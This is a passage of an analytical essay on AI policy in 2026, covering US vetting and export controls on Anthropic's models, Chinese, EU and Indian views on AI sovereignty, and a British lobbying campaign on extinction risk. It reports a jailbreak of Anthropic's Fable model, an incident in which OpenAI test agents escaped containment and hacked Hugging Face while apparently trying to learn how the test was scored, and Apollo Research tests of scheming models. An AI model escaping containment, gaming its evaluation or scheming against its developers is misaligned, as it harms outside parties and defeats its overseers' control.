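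The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their new models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, became responsible for reviewing them. When the institute was renamed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

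Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason for caution because his column gives an Anthropic model such a large role. But Politico also traced the White House's meetings to the Mythos announcement. Four current officials and five industry representatives told its reporters that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director in charge of the response, lacked the expertise or the urgency for it. His office had about three dozen staff, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. The questions it sent to companies included "What is the most effective role for the government?" Three officials said other agencies objected so strongly to its first draft of an executive order that the drafters more or less had to start again.

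The White House replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work. His critics were anonymous and may have had quarrels with his office. Still, they were complaining that the administration was too slow to deal with a dangerous model, whereas a year earlier the administration had publicly complained that other governments worried too much.

### The June order and the export controls

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on May 21 but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order on June 2, three days before the national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster.

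The new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The director must use a classified test, so outsiders will not be able to check the threshold. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described this as vetting before public release, but under the order's wording the government also gets access before the partners do.

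PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) pointed out that the scheme closely resembles Biden's testing requirement, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. The main difference is that companies can refuse. Trump stated that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The scheme also addresses only hacking. A model that could help someone design a biological virus, or one that regularly deceived its testers, would not be covered unless it was also skilled at hacking. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person is behind the attack.

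On June 12, ten days after ruling out a licensing requirement, the administration showed that it could stop a model without one. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

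The government's reason was that a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak of Fable. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new frontier models, because no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

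Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but a source at the company told CNN that it had still built a new safeguard to block the weaknesses Amazon reported. Its complaint about the process is nonetheless hard to rebut, because the letter did not explain the national security concern, and a company can hardly correct a fault or contest a finding that officials have described only orally.

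On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some approved organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, it agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government picking his customers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

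These officials still wanted to win the race with China. The Jerusalem Post reported that the government worried that military intelligence services in China and Russia might misuse the models, and Lutnick presented the approval of Fable as a way to strengthen "America's leadership in AI". An official can believe that AI is a prize and also that a particular model is too dangerous to sell freely. The two beliefs conflict when a control holds back American companies as well as their rivals, which worried Trump in May.

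### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. OpenAI was running many copies of the models as agents, which carried out tasks on their own, to measure their hacking ability, and no criminal or foreign spy had directed them. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

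OpenAI later blamed the break-in on a systemic failure of both alignment and security, and traced the behaviour that led to it back to May (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI*). The incident does not meet the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it did combine, on a small scale, the capability, tendency and opportunity that the report treats as necessary conditions. It also happened during a test, and a government that examines models only in the last month before release would probably have missed it.

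Washington's first response was restrained. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency from OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models got better at hacking (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). The break-in also brought new calls for regulation and for safer ways to test frontier models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

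Other governments reacted more strongly. On September 21, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 19 other presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. The signatories call for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability. Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany and Lawrence Wong of Singapore signed the statement. The list of signatories published that day did not include the leaders of the United States, China or Britain.

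Some of the leaders seeking AI controls consider Washington part of the problem. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said he heard the American president saying only that the United States had to beat China (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). The reporters compared the leaders' campaign to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic era. Those treaties depended on the countries that had the weapons, but most of the September signatories have no frontier AI company to restrain.

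### Whether arguments or events moved officials

In Britain in 2023, Sunak responded to arguments about AI's dangers, with no incident like the Hugging Face break-in to point to. He met the three chief executives on May 24, the extinction statement appeared on May 30, and he announced the summit on June 7. He gave developers' worries as his reason. ChatGPT had probably made him more willing to listen, but its fluent essays were better evidence of rapid progress than of a threat to national security.

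The Trump administration had access to the same arguments and was not persuaded. Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", as Platformer recalled. His colleagues then changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and their measures matched what Mythos could do. If the advocates had persuaded them, officials would probably also have tested models for signs of loss of control, but testing under the June order covers only hacking. The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the American change, because OpenAI disclosed it after the order had been signed and the export controls lifted.

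Officials who change their minds may not give their real reasons, since they would rather credit a new model than campaigners they used to mock. But the anonymous officials who spoke to Politico also cited Mythos, and they were not trying to make the White House look good. The June 12 controls are harder to interpret, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Public anger over data centres was also putting the administration at odds with its own supporters, according to Platformer, and may have made caution more attractive.

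Officials first heard what Mythos could do from Anthropic, whose chief executive had himself warned of AI's risks by signing the extinction statement. But the NSA could try the model on real software and see whether it found flaws, while nobody can run a comparable test on the claim that a future superintelligence would escape human control.

By September 2026 the two kinds of reason appeared together in the joint statement, which first mentions AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and then the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". Two days after the statement came out, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the UN that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly.

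Burnham also warned of both cyberattacks and AI that could improve itself beyond human control. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and his office said that AI had probably helped whoever attacked the work and pensions ministry that month. Organisations may report more such attacks once they know to look for them, but even a smaller rise would justify better cyber defences. A rise in attacks would be little evidence of whether AI could improve itself beyond human control. Burnham relied for that on the judgment of the AI Security Institute, other leaders and the laboratories, some of which had told him that the government needed to intervene.

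He credited Sunak, a Conservative, with setting up the institute. The warnings of 2023 kept some of their influence through a change of government because they had led to a staff of official testers whose advice a Labour prime minister was willing to act on. In Washington, too, the administration that had dismissed AI safety sent its new models for review to the body that Biden's officials had founded as the AI Safety Institute.

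## The view that dependence on foreign AI is the main danger

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company's customers abroad learned that an American official could end their access to a leading model overnight. Some governments had feared something like this for years. They worry more about relying on chips, models or cloud services that another state controls than about who leads in AI or what a powerful model might do by itself.

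AI sovereignty is a state's ability to build, run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's permission. A foreign supplier can threaten this by withholding its product, as in June, or by using it against the customer, for example to collect the customer's data. Models also reflect the assumptions of the people who trained them. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, to rely less on Chinese models and data, according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

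A government that wants sovereignty can accept second place, unlike one trying to win a race, as long as nobody can switch off its systems. But it may be uneasy about depending even on an ally. It also tends to trust a domestic model more than an equally capable foreign one, whereas an official who fears the technology itself would ask the same questions about both. The three views also lead to different judgments of open-weight models. Trump's advisers liked them as a way to spread American standards. A dependent country likes them because nobody can take back a copy it has downloaded. People worried about misuse or loss of control find them alarming for the same reason.

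### China's search for self-reliance

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It admitted that the country lacked original work in basic theory and core algorithms and was weak in high-end chips. The American export controls of October 2022 made the weakness in chips much more urgent.

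President Xi Jinping returned to the problem on April 25, 2025, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. He called AI a "strategic technology" and told his colleagues to face China's shortcomings directly, according to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted them to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to build an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments, explains that the Chinese word for "autonomously" here means free of troublesome foreign dependence.

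Xi also told the Politburo that China should "win superiority" in AI, so sovereignty is not his only aim. Two of DigiChina's contributors disagreed about what he was competing for. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw Xi's position as a response to American policies that threatened to give Washington a veto over where anyone could develop or deploy advanced AI. He thought Chinese leaders probably regarded falling behind as an existential threat, and concluded that a contest for supremacy was under way. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Chinese leaders expected to win by getting AI into use across the economy, rather than by reaching AGI first. Xi's instructions fit her reading better, since he focused on industry, data and applications and did not mention AGI. But using AI throughout an economy takes a great many chips, so Triolo's point about American control also applies to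 the strategy Loke described.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote about foreign dependence in a September 2026 article. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he complains that some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security, and he calls for more research into computing chips and software. He also warns that Chinese users send sensitive information overseas when they enter it into foreign AI products. Stopping citizens from using foreign models would not remove the danger, because attackers could still use those models against the country's power stations. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

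China is trying to depend less on other countries while offering itself to them as a supplier. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). He also welcomed the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. A government plan released the same day covers access to data, computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai government's summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

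Many developers already use Chinese models. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that China's open-weight models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face by early 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that their popularity gave Beijing a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. A supplier can't easily cut off a model that users have downloaded, but the model's content may still be a problem. Yaqiu Wang argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads with them.

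### How China pairs development with security

Chinese leaders usually mention "development" and "security" together. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that balancing them urgently required more consensus, SpaceDaily reported. Three months later, China revised its Cybersecurity Law. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, a new article in the law promises state support for AI research, data and computing, and better monitoring of risks. Xi said in Shanghai that the "fine steed of AI" should gallop with both speed and stability.

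The pairing lets leaders change the emphasis without changing the slogan. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders thought China's technology and economy compared with those of other countries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives DigiChina a recent example. She says officials treated the safety of the most powerful general models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and began to talk about it more as Chinese companies approached the frontier.

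It is often unclear which danger Chinese policymakers have in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover an accident, a cyberattack or a threat to the Communist Party. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in the DigiChina forum that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A foreign researcher can therefore read a sentence as a promise of safe AI while an official reads the same sentence as an order to buy Chinese chips.

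China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives a good reason to be cautious about such promises. It describes Chinese safety standards that include tests of whether a model can identify human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and negative opinion of China abroad as a possible security risk. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed AI safety commitments the previous December contributed to these standards. When a Chinese company reports progress on AI safety, at least some of that progress may therefore be better censorship.

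The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) presents the same mixture to other countries. Its principles include safety, controllability and respect for national sovereignty. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI and its benefits through open-source software, shared data, computing centres and help for poorer countries. One point, on AI safety, calls for risk assessment, testing, emergency response and research to make AI easier to interpret. It does not mention extinction or AI escaping human control.

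Chinese leaders also accuse Washington of misusing the idea of security. In Shanghai, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the United States would have recognised as a complaint about export controls. In his most recent major remarks, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting on November 19, he called AI and the digital economy engines of growth, and the only security issue he raised in that passage was data crossing borders (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). It was an economic meeting, so this is weak evidence that he had lost interest in other dangers.

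### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

Chinese regulators have warned that AI might escape human control. In September 2024, a safety framework drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with people for control. A second version in September 2025 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website went further and referred to risks to human survival.

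The regulator's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This could include ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which can be fixed without taking a view on superintelligence.

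Xi himself warned the Politburo about loss of control in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies generally. His Shanghai speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, according to Arcesati. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control".

Specialists disagree about how much this guides policy. They had disagreed earlier about the 2025 Politburo session, where Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Writing for DigiChina, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns yet. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that the wording was new, and noted that the summary gave safety a whole paragraph, while such documents often give it a sentence. But they thought Xi was amplifying existing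 policy, and he had not named any technology or scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how little had changed. The summary mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and the professor who lectured the Politburo specialised in older fields such as computer vision.

The Shanghai speech narrowed this disagreement but did not settle it. Arcesati thought that Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might show concern about flaws in models themselves. But she doubted that he meant alignment as foreign researchers understand it, because an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment. Lu saw a real shift in the prominence Xi gave the risks, but could not tell whether it was sincere or a way to win over foreign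 audiences who already had these worries. Schaefer expected the speech to lead to more testing of models before release.

So far, officials' actions support the doubters. Lu says that China imposes only modest requirements on the most powerful general models and concentrates on how people apply them. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring loss of control but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it looked unlikely soon. AI Safety in China also reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but a benchmark does not oblige anyone to withhold a model that does badly. Stricter rules on releasing open models would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might adopt them to keep its technology from leaking abroad. If Chinese officials blocked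 a domestic model specifically because they feared losing control of it, that would be much better evidence against the doubters.

Chinese advocates of caution have at least gained a place in the system. In early 2025 several leading institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risks. But it judged that the government backed the body mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the leaders' immediate priority was still to promote AI for economic growth. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat the second safety framework as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers think. These experts and advisers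 can become more concerned without influencing the people who allocate money and chips.

Foreign advocates have reasons to look for good news from China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. China would have to take part in such a halt, so signs of Chinese interest make the proposal look more feasible.

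In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Beijing refused. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Yet that same weekend Chen, the security minister, had published an article warning of six main risks. One was a threat to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). In China Daily's account of the article, the danger always comes from people, such as spies, hackers and hostile foreigners, and never from an AI system acting on its own.

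Guo did not answer the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and it is unclear whether he rejected the argument or only distrusted the people making it. A government worried about dependence has an obvious reason for distrust, because a slowdown proposed by the leading companies could leave their competitors permanently behind. But one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

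Chinese officials are also willing to discuss superintelligence with the United States, though they have not adopted the word themselves. American officials said that Xi and Trump had agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Asked why the Americans had written "super intelligence", a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected their choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later, Guo called the talks a dialogue on AI and said the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology, as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026) reported.

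### Technological sovereignty in the European Union

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, estimated in a 2024 review of European competitiveness for the European Commission that the European Union depends on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Commission uses "technological sovereignty" to mean reducing this dependence in critical technologies while continuing to trade. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The centres would let European companies train models in Europe, but American companies would probably still design most of the chips.

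The EU can also exercise sovereignty by making rules for companies it does not own. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risks are specific to the most capable models, and they can spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is presumed to pose them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, specifies four risks they should examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

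European law therefore addresses loss of control more directly than the American order of June 2026, under which models are tested only for hacking. But the Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe and cannot make a company keep offering one. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, its European customers could not use the Act to get them back.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) uses the Pentagon's break with Anthropic to argue that a European company that refused a military use of its model could rely only on its contract, because no EU regulator could take up the case. Member states wanted to keep defence in national hands, so the EU's rules on loss of control do not cover a purely military system.

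It is harder to tell how far the Pentagon dispute and the export controls changed European defence thinking. Duffy argued in the week after the break that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was damaging America's credibility, because foreign buyers had valued American companies' freedom from government pressure. That is an American's forecast, not evidence of what European ministries decided. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that Europe faced threatening adversaries and needed "to have our own capabilities". He was responding to Pope Leo XIV's call for AI disarmament, and his company sells such capabilities. Mistral had also been building defence models with the German company Helsing since early 2025, a year before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Europeans had had reason to worry since at least March 2025, when Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence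 with Ukraine. The events of 2026 strengthened an existing case for European military AI.

The clearest European statements on extinction come from the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. She quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning in her State of the Union speech in September 2023, and three years later she signed the Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call for control of frontier models. Her support for gigafactories shows that she does not see the danger as a reason for Europe to build less. Her statements are not evidence of what the EU's defence ministers believe about extinction, and because of the AI Act's exemption, the ministers have not had to take a position on it when they buy AI.

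### India's sovereign models

India has a large technology industry but no company at the frontier, and it depends on American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed rules that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could buy. Trump withdrew the rules in May before they took effect, but they had shown that even a friendly country could face a quota.

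India's government had begun to prepare earlier. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 10,300 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for subsidised computing, data and Indian models. A year later it chose Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, to build a sovereign language model. The government wants systems that work in India's many languages and run on computers inside the country. Such systems reduce dependence on foreign models and on foreign companies that might collect Indian data, but a shortage of American chips would still stop work on them.

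The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They list loss of control as a risk, but describe it in terms of disruption to public order and safety. They also list market concentration and geopolitical instability as systemic risks. An Indian official who uses that term may be thinking of a supplier that stops delivering, while a European official would use it for a model that is too powerful.

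Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their shared future. He did not say whether he thought those people were wrong, and the guidelines his government published nine months later do not discuss human extinction.

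## Lawmakers who take human extinction from AI seriously

Few governments mention human extinction when they set AI policy, but some legislators give it as a main reason for new laws. They believe that companies may soon build a superintelligence that people cannot control and that could kill everyone. The most active are backbenchers, members of the House of Lords, or minority-party members of Congress, so they can propose laws but seldom have the votes to pass them.

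### Their reasons and what they want

Much of their case rests on who is giving the warning. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, wrote that if the heads of the major AI companies acknowledge they are losing control of a dangerous technology, society would be irresponsible to let them carry on (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A legislator can follow this reasoning without knowing how a language model works. But the executives' best-known warnings are about what might happen, and admitting that they could lose control is weaker than admitting that they are already losing it.

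Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that companies were competing to develop superintelligence. He feared that Britain had only about five years to protect people from the risks, including extinction, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, points to AI systems that have already hacked companies and broken into government systems. These incidents show that AI agents can do things their makers never authorised, but they are much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everyone. To support that claim, Lake cites an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and who thought superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within this decade (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake almost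 certainly meant Jacob Coxon, whose warning had alarmed Congress two months earlier.

Some peers have looked for precedents. In a second Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026), one speaker recalled international agreements that more than 98 per cent of countries had ratified and that had made the world safer despite their flaws. The same speaker praised the committee on human fertilisation that Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. It proposed a ban on experiments with human embryos more than 14 days old before scientists could keep an embryo alive that long. This is a good example of a country setting a limit in advance, but a limit on superintelligent AI would be harder to apply because researchers have no agreed test for when a system has become superintelligent.

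These lawmakers want four main measures, often in combination: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause in advanced AI development, licensing, and powers to shut systems down in an emergency. The choice depends partly on what a legislator thinks would go wrong. A ban makes sense to someone who thinks no superintelligence could be safe, while a pause suits someone who expects researchers or regulators to catch up. Licensing relies on tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A shutdown power is useful only if officials notice the danger in time and the system cannot stop them from acting.

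### ControlAI's briefings

The best-documented attempt to persuade legislators is a British campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. When the campaign started in December 2024, ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians without an introduction, offered them a 45-minute briefing and asked them to sign a public statement.

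García Martínez, one of ControlAI's policy advisers, describes the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By mid-May 2025, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of those briefed signed, although people had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would ever support such strong wording.

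The statement's signatories begin by recalling the extinction warning of 2023, which they attribute to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. They credit specialised AI with helping growth, innovation and public services, but say superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". They say Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

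García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the people ControlAI met were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mainly used chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several lawmakers said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

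### What persuaded them and what did not

The names on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement worked better with lawmakers than any of ControlAI's own arguments. If García Martínez simply asserted that AI could cause extinction, lawmakers were likely to ask how, and a policy adviser lacked the authority to convince them. It was more effective to hand them the list of signatories, explain who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and point out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers looked for names they recognised, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. They then wanted to know what had worried these people.

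Some replied that the executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. These examples counter the suspicion of greed, but experts can be sincere and still be wrong about the future.

Evidence that voters cared also helped. ControlAI had commissioned a YouGov poll in which 79 per cent of respondents supported a British AI regulator, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Lawmakers generally responded well to the poll, though some paid more attention to polls than others. They also liked newspaper articles and often asked to keep them. The poll shows that people like the idea of safety rules, but they might support them because of fraud or lost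 jobs, without thinking about extinction.

ControlAI's staff also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. Most lawmakers understood the comparison, though the conversation could drift from AI to bridges. To make loss of control less abstract, the staff described tests by Apollo Research in which AI models had schemed against their developers' intentions. They also quoted Peter Kyle's warning in Munich.

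Technical words such as "AGI" and "jailbreaking" caused confusion. The idea of a scheming machine also confused people if it came up too early, because some assumed that only a conscious or evil system could scheme. Everyday experience of AI was another obstacle. One aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were fatalistic because governments had not even managed to keep videos of suicides off the internet.

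García Martínez drew these lessons from making the pitch, and ControlAI did not run an experiment in which only some lawmakers saw the names. But the staff had good reason to notice what worked, and the result is plausible because a legislator with no time to study AI has to decide whom to trust.

### Comparing the campaign with eight others

By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author reported these figures and put ControlAI's success rate at about 48.5 per cent, up from one in three a year earlier. The later rate excludes anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting or signed without a meeting, so the two rates may not be comparable.

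Both evaluators belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the group and are still members. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism, but concluded that donors should give ControlAI more money. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns.

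| Campaign and its aim | Who signed or joined | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour: a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge: a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network: Conservative support for environmental principles | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
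| Net Zero Scrutiny Group: opposition to net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign: a pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace: voters committed to climate action | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK: parliamentary groups on international development | More than 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |
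| Friends of the Earth: a binding climate law | 412 signatures on a Commons motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

The evaluators calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, twice as many as Zero Hour, the campaign they consider most similar. But both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year, and it is MPs who can bring down a government and have the final say on most laws. In total, ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs and Zero Hour 192. The People's Pledge signed up 87 in its first year.

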